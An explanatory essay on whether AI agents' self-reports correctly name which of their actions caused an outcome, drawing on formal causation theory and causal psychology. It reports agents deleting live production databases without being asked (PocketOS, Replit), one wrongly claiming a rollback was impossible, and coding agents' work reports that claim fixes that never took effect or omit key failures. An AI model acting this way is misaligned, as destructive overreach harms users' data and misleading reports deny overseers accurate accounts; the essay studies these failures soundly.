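# How accurately AI agents say which of their actions caused an outcome

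## What is an agent being asked when it is asked why something happened?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained to continue text. Surrounding software gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as ones for searching files or running commands. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next request. The run ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another request.

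An agent's trajectory is the ordered series of its actions and their results. The outcome is the state the trajectory leaves behind, such as a repaired program or an empty table. The surrounding software records the actions in a log, while the agent's self-report is its own account of what it did and why the outcome came about. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of 5,851 coding sessions, is based on the fact that the agent writes its plan and its report but not the log. A reader can therefore check the report against the log.

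Few readers do this in full. Developers hand over a task, come back to a message and use it to decide what to accept. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that other agents that pick up the work later also depend on such records.

People also question agents after something has gone wrong. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, confirmed two days later that the data had been recovered. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published its answer, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The answer, as quoted in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was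 given*, includes the line "I guessed instead of verifying." It mixes claims that a log can confirm (a destructive command ran, and nobody had asked for it) with a different kind of claim, that the agent guessed.

### An invented example

A simpler case, made up for the purpose, helps to keep these things apart. An operator tells an agent to clear old test records. The agent then does five things:

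1. It reads a settings file, which lists a test database and the live one.
2. It picks the live database instead of the test one.
3. It counts the records that match.
4. It runs the deletion.
5. It reports that "the deletion command removed customer records".

The report is true, but it leaves out step 2, where the run went wrong. The operator had asked for the same deletion on the test database.

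### Three kinds of account

An agent can give an account of itself at three moments, and the accounts are different kinds of evidence.

Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. In the example, this might be a line between steps 1 and 2 about which database to open. The model reads its own earlier text, so this line can influence the choice. The line may still be incomplete or irrelevant, and users often see little of the chain of thought. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separate reasoning text in only 670 of their sessions. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggested to them that it was a summary rather than the reasoning itself.

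An agent writes its closing report after the work is done, so the report cannot have influenced the work. Usually nobody has asked about a particular step, so the model also determines which steps the report mentions. Step 5 is a report of this kind.

An agent also answers a later "why?" after the work is done, but it is replying to somebody, and the question supplies part of the answer. Someone who asks "Why did you delete the customer records?" is telling the agent that the records are gone and assuming that the agent deleted them.

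In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents could supply a good deal of information on request that they had left out of their reports. They stopped at four points in each of 37 coding tasks and wrote questions about what had failed, what the agent had decided and which risks remained. Copies of the agent at those points answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, while a model that had read only the user's instructions and the agent's reports up to then answered 52.0% correctly. These questions were mostly about what had happened and how things stood, so the high score doesn't show that agents can accurately say what caused an outcome. Xu and colleagues also stress that a supervisor who has never heard of a failure has no reason to ask about it.

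Later answers can also be plainly wrong. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes a Replit agent that reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered his data.

### What "why?" asks for

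The same why-question can have different right answers, depending on which alternative the asker has in mind. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, often without stating the alternative. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, use a stock example from philosophy in which "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and not somebody else, or why he ate an apple and not something else.

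The answer to "Why are the customer records gone?" also depends on the contrast the operator has in mind. If the operator is asking why these records are gone when others are still there, the deletion command is a fair answer. If the operator is asking why customer records were deleted instead of the test records, the answer is the choice of the live database. An operator who has just ordered a deletion is almost certainly asking the second question.

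Miller also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, for no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. Both questions can be asked about an agent's choices. If an operator asks an agent why it opened the live database, the agent might reply that it wanted to clear the test records. That may be its actual purpose, but the operator still does not know what led it to open the wrong database.

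Miller ranks why-questions as harder than "what?" and "how?" questions. To answer one, an explainer has to imagine that an event had not happened and work out what would have happened instead, which is called a counterfactual. The explainer must then pick from the many causes the one or two worth telling, and this choice depends on the listener.

### Four questions about a cited action

When an agent cites one of its actions as the reason for an outcome, four things may be in doubt, and the evidence for each is different.

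*Did the action happen?* The log is the natural place to check. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that listed a chart button among "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip. It had written the tooltip and imported it into the chart's code, but the button never displayed it. An agent can also run a check on something other than what it delivers. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

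*Did the action make a difference?* An agent can take an action that changes nothing. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues tried to fix a program that reported missing database tables. It added calls to a routine that creates tables and said this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every block of commands that began with a comment, and every block did. In the invented example, the count at step 3 happened but made no difference to the loss. A common first test is whether the outcome would have occurred without the action. If it would not have, the action is a but-for cause. Steps 2 and 4 both pass this test, which is the source of the problem with the agent's report. The log alone seldom shows whether an action made a difference, since it records only what happened.

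*Did the agent leave out something more important?* An omission is a fault only if the missing item mattered more than the items included. The reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied mentioned only about one action in eleven. Xu and colleagues describe an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites. It had noticed that with certain custom user accounts, a password change could cause a server error on the user's other device instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not convey this. A passing mention may not be enough either. In another Django run, the report mentioned a test with a fake database program but did not identify the two test scripts the agent had written or explain what each was for.

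An important cause may also lie outside the agent's actions. Farrant, following Crane, writes that the PocketOS agent deleted the backups as well as the database. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the loss of the backups, with an "allegedly", to a cloud provider. If Gizmodo's account is right, a list of the rules the agent broke could not fully explain why the company lost its data.

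*Is the stated reason for the action the real one?* The PocketOS agent wrote that it had deleted the database to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials. A log could show whether a mismatch came up shortly before the deletion, but not whether the agent would have left the database alone without it. In the invented example, the agent might say that it chose the live database because the settings file listed it first. If it would have chosen that database whatever the order, then it correctly reported the action that caused the outcome but gave a false reason for it.

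### Faithful, plausible, and true but misleading

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's decision, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. For agents, it is useful to widen the definition of "faithful" slightly, so that an account is faithful to the extent that it names the factors that really produced the behaviour or the outcome.

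The word has other uses, which causes confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some authors use it to mean faithfulness to the user's input. Yang and colleagues call a report unfaithful when the agent's records contradict or fail to support a claim in it. The sentence about the deletion command meets their standard but does poorly by the wider standard, because it names one factor and omits the factor that set this run apart from a harmless one.

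Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model's reasoning as possibly the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testing whether people work better with the explanations doesn't measure it either. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the meaningful highlights accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model decided. An operator's satisfaction with an agent's report is likewise weak evidence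 that the report is faithful.

Conversely, a model may give a wrong answer but a faithful account of how it got there, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the process it describes loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

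None of this requires a false sentence. Harding and colleagues show with a holiday tan how much a true answer depends on its listener. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she was just in Rome. In their model, Rome and sunshine together produce a tan, and so does a tanning salon alone:

tan = (Rome and sunshine) or salon

Bob knows only that Alice is tanned, which leaves five possible combinations of the three factors. If he takes "I was in Rome" as a statement of a cause, two remain, and the sun was shining in both, so he also learns about the weather. If he had already known about the trip, the same true reply might not have answered his question.

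Suppose the operator finds customer records missing. Another program may have removed them, the deletion command may have had a faulty filter that caught too much, or the agent may have opened the live database by mistake. The answer "The deletion command removed customer records" rules out the other program but doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right. It may also mislead, because listeners assume that a speaker mentions what matters. The operator will look for the fault in the command and could spend the afternoon checking a filter that worked, and the agent might open the live database again on its next run.

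### How a language model writes the account

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token from the text so far, called its context. The software then selects a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The model produced both the deletion command and the report at step 5 this way. By step 5, the context may contain the operator's instruction, the earlier actions and their results, and any chain of thought the software has kept.

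Sarkar (2024) concludes from this, as the paper's title puts it, that *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, because producing an explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", with no built-in tie to the execution it is supposed to explain. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree, and think genuine introspection unlikely. But the argument does not fully support Sarkar's title. Nothing guarantees that an explanation generated as new text is accurate, but it may still be. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model has any knowledge of its own workings that an observer lacks.

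*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that people cannot inspect the workings of their brains either, yet they still explain themselves by giving reasons rather than describing mechanisms. This is a fair reply to the view that an explanation must trace the mechanism, but it leaves open whether the reasons that people or models give are the right ones.

A model can get a lot right by reading its context. If the line that opened the live database is still there, the model can report it correctly, as could anyone with the log. If the software has cut or condensed that part of a long run, the model may fill the gap with what usually happens in such tasks. The wording of the question also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the person they are talking to. An angry question after a disaster may well lead the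 model to confess, whether or not the details of its confession are correct.

The reason for step 2 is harder to recover than the step itself. The log shows which database the agent opened but not why. Unless some chain of thought from that moment survives, a model that answers from the log has to infer the reason from the same few lines the operator could read.

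## When does an action count as a cause of an outcome?

Philosophers use the term "actual causation" for the relation described by a causal claim about a single event, such as "the faulty brakes caused this accident." "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a more general claim, about kinds of events. An operator who asks where the customer records went is asking about actual causation, because they want to know what happened to those particular records, which the general effect of deletion commands can't tell them.

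In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl trace the most familiar test for actual causation to the philosopher David Hume. He wrote in 1748 of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers call this the but-for test.

In the invented database run, the choice of the live database (step 2) and the deletion (step 4) pass the test, and the count (step 3) fails it. Step 1 has no result until somebody decides whether the agent, without the settings file, would have asked for an address or guessed one.

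### Writing the dependencies down

A structural causal model makes such assumptions explicit. It consists of variables and equations. Each variable stands for something that could have gone differently, and here 1 means that it happened and 0 that it did not. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. For the database run, one equation does most of the work:

customer records lost = live database opened and deletion run

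The count does not appear in it, which is the formal way of saying that the count made no difference.

In Halpern and Pearl's definition, only endogenous variables can be causes. A variable is endogenous if its value comes from an equation in the model, and the agent's actions are variables of this kind. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and represent whatever the modeller takes for granted. Here that could be the operator's instruction, the contents of the settings file and the random draws that select each token.

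The modeller works out what would have happened otherwise by deleting a variable's equation, setting the variable to a chosen value and solving the remaining equations. This is called an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x). In the database run, do(live database opened = 0) gives "customer records lost = 0". The equations work in one direction only, like assignments in a computer program. Restoring the records from a backup changes the value of "customer records lost", but not which database the agent opened.

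Halpern and Pearl define causes with a model that already contains causal relationships. They argue that this is not circular because the model's equations express general knowledge, such as that a deletion removes records from whichever database is open, and the definition applies that knowledge to find what caused a particular event.

### When either deletion would have been enough

An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. Suppose that sub-agents A and B delete the same customer records at the same moment. If either had not acted, the other would still have removed the records. Neither deletion is therefore a but-for cause, even though both sub-agents are obviously responsible. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

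In preemption, one event causes an outcome before another that would have caused it. Suppose one deletion runs at noon and another deletion of the same records is queued for one o'clock. The records would have been gone by evening even without the noon deletion. Yet the noon deletion plainly removed them, and the one o'clock deletion ran on an empty table. In the standard example from the literature, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first.

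According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of debate have cast doubt on any simple but-for analysis. Hitchcock (2007) found none of the many attempts to deal with these two problems entirely satisfactory. He also notes that David Lewis, whose 1973 theory popularized the approach, did not accept overdetermination as a counterexample.

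### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl's idea is that an outcome may depend on its cause only once something else has been changed or held still. They published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. All the versions have three conditions. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and situation, when:

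- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: the outcome depends on X = x in the way described below.
- AC3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

X can be a combination of events, and AC3 excludes any that contribute nothing to the outcome. Without AC3, dropping a lit match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

The versions differ only in AC2. The 2005 version divides the variables into a set W, which the tester may change, and a set Z, which contains X and everything else. There must be an alternative value x′ and a setting w′ such that:

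- (a) do(X = x′, W = w′) prevents the outcome;
- (b) do(X = x, W = w′) does not prevent it, even if the tester applies w′ to only some of the variables in W and resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

Part (a) applies the but-for test under altered circumstances. Part (b) requires that the alterations not interfere with how the outcome actually came about.

The shorter 2015 version requires a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that do(X = x′, W = w) prevents the outcome. The tester may hold other events only at their actual values, which makes part (b) unnecessary. Every but-for cause is a cause under both versions, since the tester can leave W empty.

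For the two sub-agents, the equation is:

records lost = A deletes or B deletes

Under the 2005 definition, the tester may suppose that B did not delete the records. The loss then depends on A's deletion, so A's deletion is a cause, and by the same argument so is B's. Under the 2015 definition, the tester may not suppose this, because B did delete the records. With B's deletion in place, the records are lost whatever A does. They survive only if neither A nor B deletes them, so the two deletions together are the cause and each is only part of it.

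Halpern sees an argument for each verdict. Calling each deletion a cause seems natural, while the 2015 definition distinguishes this case from the original run, where stopping either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the customer records. The difference matters to an operator because repairing sub-agent A alone would have saved nothing in this case.

Preemption needs a better model. If the only variables are the two deletions and the loss, the equation has the same form as before and nothing distinguishes noon from one o'clock. Following Halpern and Pearl's treatment of the rocks, the modeller adds variables for which deletion removed the records:

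noon removes = noon runs

one o'clock removes = one o'clock runs and noon does not remove

records lost = noon removes or one o'clock removes

Under the 2015 definition, the tester can freeze "one o'clock removes" at its actual value, 0. If the noon deletion is then cancelled, the records survive, so the noon deletion is a cause. The one o'clock deletion is not a cause, because if it is cancelled, the records are still deleted at noon, whatever the tester freezes.

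The 2005 definition gives the same verdicts. The one o'clock deletion is still not a cause, even if the tester supposes that the noon deletion never ran. Under that supposition, part (b) also requires the records to be lost when "one o'clock removes" is set back to its actual value of 0, but they survive.

Halpern and Pearl conclude from such cases that we can argue one event was the cause, rather than another, only if some variable would have had a different value had the other event been the cause. In a murder trial, that variable might be the side the bullet entered from. Here it could be the number of rows each deletion removed, which was thousands at noon and none at one o'clock.

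The 2005 definition sometimes counts too many things as causes. Halpern borrows an example from Livengood in which a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. The two votes for the loser did not cause the victory, but the 2005 definition counts them as causes if there is also a third candidate who receives no votes. This is because it allows the tester to move eight of the winner's votes to the third candidate. The winner then leads the third candidate by 9 votes to 8, so moving one of the loser's votes to the third candidate would produce a tie. The 2015 definition does not allow the tester to move the eight votes.

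An agent might take credit in a similar way. Suppose it backs up some records, nobody deletes them, and it reports that they are safe because of the backup. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the 2005 definition, the backup is a cause of the records' survival, because the test allows us to suppose that someone deleted them. Under the 2015 definition, the backup is only part of a cause, and the other part is that nobody deleted the records.

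An agent also cannot show that its action caused an outcome just by tracing a chain of causes from one to the other. Suppose the agent introduces a bug, a test fails, the agent fixes the bug, and the program works. The bug caused the fix, and the fix caused the program to work, but the program would have worked without either. Under both definitions, the bug is not a cause of the working program. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a factory worker whose finger is severed and sewn back on. The accident is not a cause of the finger working a month later.

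### How much of a cause?

With 11 voters, a candidate may win by 11 votes to 0 or by 6 to 5. Under the 2005 definition each of the winner's voters is a cause in both elections, though a single vote matters much more in the close one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference with a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. An action that is not a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the winner's voters scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people must switch before the outcome depends on a given voter, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. When the two sub-agents delete the records together, the outcome depends on either deletion only once the other is removed, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

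In cases of preemption, the score depends on which situations the tester is allowed to consider. The noon deletion scores 1 if the tester may consider a case in which the one o'clock deletion runs on a full table and removes nothing. If the tester rules that case out as absurd, the tester has to cancel the one o'clock deletion first, and the noon deletion scores 1/2. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the corresponding score for Suzy's throw depends on a ranking of how normal the situations are.

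Miller reports an experiment with a triangle-counting game in which a version of this measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual model did. But the measure doesn't help decide which action the agent's closing report should mention first, because opening the live database and running the deletion both score 1.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what a person could have known. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by probability. Suppose a firing squad has ten shooters, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The shooter with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10.

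Whether an AI agent has beliefs to put into this formula is debatable. Chockler and Halpern also consider what a doctor *should* have known before prescribing a drug, and that version is easier to apply to an agent. If the settings file plainly labelled the live database, the agent's blame is high whatever it believed, if anything. They stress that neither measure settles moral responsibility, which also depends on intentions and the available alternatives.

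### What the listener does not know yet

A cause need not be a useful answer. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl therefore define explanation separately, relative to the set of situations that the listener considers possible. A fact explains an outcome when:

- EX1: the outcome occurs in all of these situations.
- EX2: wherever the fact holds, it is enough to satisfy AC1 and AC2 for the outcome.
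- EX3: no smaller part of the fact satisfies EX2.
- EX4: the fact holds in some of these situations and not in others, so it would be news.

Suppose the operator knows that the deletion ran but doesn't know which database the agent opened. The agent may have opened the live database, or it may have opened the test database and some other program removed the customer records. "The deletion ran" fails EX4 because the operator already knew it. "The agent opened the live database" meets all four conditions. In its closing report, the agent therefore named a cause but did not give this operator an explanation.

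A colleague who knows nothing about the run may need to hear both that the agent opened the live database and that it deleted the records. Without the first fact, the deletion might have run on the test database, and without the second, the agent might have deleted nothing. Halpern and Pearl make a similar point about a fire that needed two arsonists, where investigators who are told about only one still have to look for the other. Incomplete explanations can still be useful, and Halpern and Pearl grade them by probability. Suppose the colleague learns only that the agent opened the live database, and thinks it 90% likely that the agent then deleted the records. That answer is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

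Harding and colleagues keep EX1 but don't require the other three conditions. They argue that many of the features in Halpern and Pearl's definition arise on their own when a speaker chooses words with the listener's knowledge in mind.

Asking why one thing happened *rather than* another narrows the answer further. For such questions, Halpern and Pearl change part (a) of AC2 so that the intervention must produce the stated alternative, not merely prevent the outcome. Suppose the database run could end with the loss of customer records, test records or nothing, and the agent had only the two databases to choose from. Changing step 2, the choice of database, makes the agent delete test records instead, while changing step 4, the deletion command, makes it delete nothing. So the choice of database is the cause of losing customer records rather than test records, and the deletion command is the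 cause of losing customer records rather than nothing.

An action can be a cause of when an outcome happens without being a cause of the outcome itself. Suppose heavy rain in April prevents a forest from catching fire in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Halpern and Pearl conclude that the rain did not cause the fire but did cause it to happen in June rather than May. Likewise, an agent that delays someone else's deletion of records by an hour is a cause of the deletion's timing, but not of the deletion.

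### Actions the agent did not take

Suppose the agent never checked the address of the database before deleting anything, and that a check would have revealed the mistake and stopped it. The equation becomes:

customer records lost = live database opened and deletion run and address not checked

Not checking the address is now a but-for cause like the other two. But the operator did not check it either, nor did anyone else in the company.

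Halpern and Pearl discuss an example by Sarah McGrath in which Billy promises to water Suzy's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. Vladimir Putin also failed to water it. They avoid counting his failure as a cause by leaving him out of the model, or by declaring the case in which he waters the plant too far-fetched to consider. The modeller has to defend such choices, and some are less obvious. For example, they think it reasonable to keep Suzy's sister in the model if she has a key and drops in, even though she promised nothing.

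An instruction to confirm the target before any deletion plays the same role as Billy's promise, so the missing check clearly belongs in the model. A second agent that happened to have access to the database is more like the sister.

Whether the check would have worked is a separate factual question. When the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, it implied that verifying would have made a difference. A complete log can confirm that no check took place, but not that a check would have found anything or that the agent would have acted on it. If the address was an unlabelled string of numbers, looking at it again might have changed nothing.

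The philosopher Ned Hall doubts that omissions cause things in the same sense as actions. According to Halpern and Pearl, he distinguishes causation as dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, from causation as production, where one event helps bring about another. Halpern and Pearl think one definition can cover both. Dependence is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a check can prevent a future loss even if its absence did not "produce" the last one.

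### Whose model, and whose idea of normal?

All these verdicts depend on the chosen model, and critics object that this makes causation a matter of opinion. Halpern and Pearl consider it an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause usually disagree about how the world works or what is worth considering, and specifying a model makes that disagreement explicit.

The reply is convincing when the dispute is about facts. The count at step 3 made no difference, assuming the agent could delete without counting. But if the software allows a deletion only after a count, step 3 is a but-for cause, and someone can check this by reading the software's code.

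Two models can agree on every fact and still differ on what counts as a cause. Halpern shows that extra variables can turn part of a cause into a cause. Suppose sub-agents A and B both deleted the records, and the model has variables for "only A deleted", "only B deleted" and "both deleted", with the records lost if any of the three holds. If the first two are held at 0, removing A's deletion saves the records, so even under the 2015 definition A's deletion is a full cause. Halpern defends this by arguing that somebody who includes these variables must care how the loss came about. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that such judgements can be partly subjective but denies that this makes causation completely subjective. Anyone grading agents' accounts should settle on the variables before reading the accounts, or two graders could mark the same sentence differently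 without either making a mistake.

Some cases also seem to need a notion of what is normal. Suppose the software permits a bulk deletion only if a backup exists. An agent makes a backup, the deletion runs, and the agent restores the records. Under every version of the definition, the backup is a cause of the records' survival, because if the deletion is held fixed, the records would have been lost without the backup. But without the backup, the deletion would not have run and the records would have been safe anyway. Halpern discusses a poisoning story with the same structure and concludes that no version handles it without an addition. His remedy, developed with Hitchcock, is to ignore any imagined situation that is less normal than what really happened. A deletion without a backup breaks the software's rule, so it is ignored, and the backup no longer counts as a cause.

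It is hard to decide what counts as normal, because the word can mean either what usually happens or what the rules require. An agent that routinely skips a required check acts normally in the first sense but not in the second. Including normality still brings the definition of a cause closer to ordinary judgement, since people also tend to pick abnormal events as causes.

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential and counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. He builds twelve formal definitions by combining different notions of sufficiency and necessity, and recommends one. Andreas and Günther (2022) handle overdetermination without imagining that either cause was absent. They start from a model that contains the dependencies but no information about what happened, add one event and see whether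 the outcome follows. Each sub-agent's deletion passes this test and so counts as a cause, as it does under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition. Halpern says that he knows no convincing way to prove any definition right, and that the most anyone can do is show that one is useful.

Formal definitions of cause can also be hard to apply to a real agent. Under the 2015 definition, a tester may have to try many combinations of frozen events, and 50 other steps give about a quadrillion combinations. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

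The equations are also deterministic, while a language model selects its tokens partly at random. An agent that opened the live database today might open the test database tomorrow from the same context. Halpern and Pearl's framework can handle this by assigning probabilities to the exogenous variables, but for a language model, investigators can't read those probabilities from the log and have to estimate them by rerunning the agent.

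## Which actions do people pick as causes when they watch others act?

An outcome usually has more causes than people name. In the invented database run, the choice of the live database and the deletion command are both but-for causes of the loss, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1, but someone who watched the run would probably name one of them as "the" cause. Psychologists call this choice causal selection. They mostly study it by giving participants short written stories and asking to what extent each character caused the outcome. They change one detail at a time, such as whether a character had permission.

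### Broken rules and unusual events

The best-known of these stories comes from an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) discuss in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Department policy allows administrative assistants, but not professors, to take them. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and there are none left when the receptionist needs one. Both did the same thing, and a pen would have remained if either had not taken one. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and that the assistant did not.

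In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 stories of this kind from 20 papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each one. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it, Billy climbs on although he is not allowed to, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break. Across the collection, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if the story presented it as abnormal, meaning rare or forbidden. The effect was larger for forbidden events.

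Participants may be assigning blame when they say what caused an outcome. When Lagnado and Channon asked participants to rate both in 2008, the two sets of ratings were highly correlated. But blame can't fully explain their answers. Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red one is not. People favour the red wire as the cause, though nobody blames the wire.

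The preference for abnormal events also reverses in some cases. Harding and colleagues cite five studies from 2015 to 2023 as evidence that people pick the abnormal event when the outcome needed both events, but the normal one when either would have been enough. Suppose two sub-agents delete the same records at once and only one had permission. By this pattern, people should lean towards naming the one that had permission, even though they would be expected to blame the other.

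Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, found that people's causal judgements no longer depended on how usual an action was if the actions produced the outcome only with some probability. This makes it harder to apply the findings to AI agents, because their actions often have uncertain results.

It is also unclear whether people see someone who breaks a rule as less of a cause when everybody expects them to break it. Halpern and Hitchcock consider an unreliable neighbour who promises to look after the flowers while the owner is away. They suspect that the neighbour's known unreliability makes him no less guilty, but that people would see him as less of a cause and shift some of the causal responsibility to the owner, who chose him. They say this needs testing. An operator who gives a live database to an agent with a record of skipping checks is in much the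 same position as the owner.

### Deliberate acts and things left undone

The legal theorists Hart and Honoré observed that when a human action and a natural event both contribute to an outcome, people favour the free and deliberate action as the cause. Lagnado and Channon tested a more precise version of this idea in chains of events. According to Carro and Lagnado (2026) in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants rated intentional actions, and actions with foreseeable results, higher for both cause and blame than unintentional actions or physical events.

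People are also more likely to pick an action as the cause than a failure to act. But what the person knew can outweigh this, as in a story from *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025). Janet's job is to oil the machines in a factory, and one day she forgets. Kate, who works in human resources, knows how to oil them, but it is not her responsibility. She notices that Janet has forgotten and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. According to the study's labels, the majority answer is that Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown.

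An agent that saw a warning and carried on is in Kate's position. Whether it reports having seen the warning can change how people judge it.

### Early and late events

In a thought experiment by the psychologists Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram (1990), two players each toss a coin and win money only if the coins match. The first player gets heads and the second gets tails. People tend to hold the second player responsible for the loss, even though both tosses mattered equally.

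People are also more likely to pick late events as causes in chains, where the last step is closest to the outcome. But Reuter and colleagues (2014) found that this preference almost disappears if the earlier person broke a rule and the later one did not. According to Zhang and colleagues, people are also more likely to pick an early event if it determined the course of later events.

These tendencies favor different actions in the database run. The deletion command came last and directly removed the records, so an observer might pick it as the cause. But the operator had ordered a deletion, whereas nobody had asked the agent to open the live database, and that choice determined which records the command would remove. If Reuter's result applies here, an observer who knows the instruction should not give the command much extra weight for coming last. An observer who knows only the sequence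 of actions lacks this reason to consider earlier ones.

### Imagining the scene without the cause

Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, argues that people judge what caused an outcome by running a kind of mental simulation. To do this, they need a mental model of how things behave, and they must be able to change something in that model and work out what would follow.

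The counterfactual simulation model describes how an observer judges causes, such as when ball A hits ball B and B rolls through a gate. To judge whether A caused this, the observer imagines where B would have gone without A. Nobody can do this precisely, so the model adds random error to the imagined path and repeats the simulation many times. The strength of the cause is the proportion of simulations in which the outcome changes. If B misses the gate in 80 of 100 simulations, A scores 0.8.

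Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, tested whether people judge causes by simulating what would have happened without them. They showed participants pairs of scenes in which the same events happened, but the outcome without the cause would have been different. A simple way to build such a pair is to place an obstacle in one scene where ball B would have gone if ball A had not hit it. Participants' judgements differed greatly within pairs, and the simulation model fitted them better than a rival model that used only what actually happened. Earlier eye-tracking work also supports the simulation model, because people watching collisions look along the path a ball would have taken if it had not been hit.

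In a second experiment with several candidate causes, people were sensitive to more than one aspect of causation. MIT CSAIL's *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgment*, a summary of the project, distinguishes whether a cause affected whether the outcome occurred from whether it affected how the outcome occurred. The second kind of effect explains why an observer would still call the noon deletion a cause when another was queued for one o'clock. The noon deletion changed how the records were lost, though not whether they were lost.

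Omissions are harder to simulate than actions, because an observer can remove an action in one obvious way but can add a missing one in many. Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, extended the model to omissions and tested it in three experiments on physical interactions. They point out that anyone who calls an omission a cause has to decide which variables matter and what values they could have taken. For the missing check in the database run, an observer has to imagine a particular check, and a glance at the database's name might have turned out differently from a search of its contents.

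The model depends on how the observer expects things to behave. People have much more experience with moving objects and other people than with language models, so an observer who tries to imagine what an agent would have done without a particular line in its instructions may instead imagine what a human colleague would have done.

### Weighing usual and unusual actions

Simulating the absence of each action does not distinguish the two causes in the database run, because the records survive if either action is removed. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, also consider how normal each action is. The idea first appeared in Icard and Knobe (2016), *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*. People imagine alternatives at random, but normal events come to mind more often than abnormal ones.

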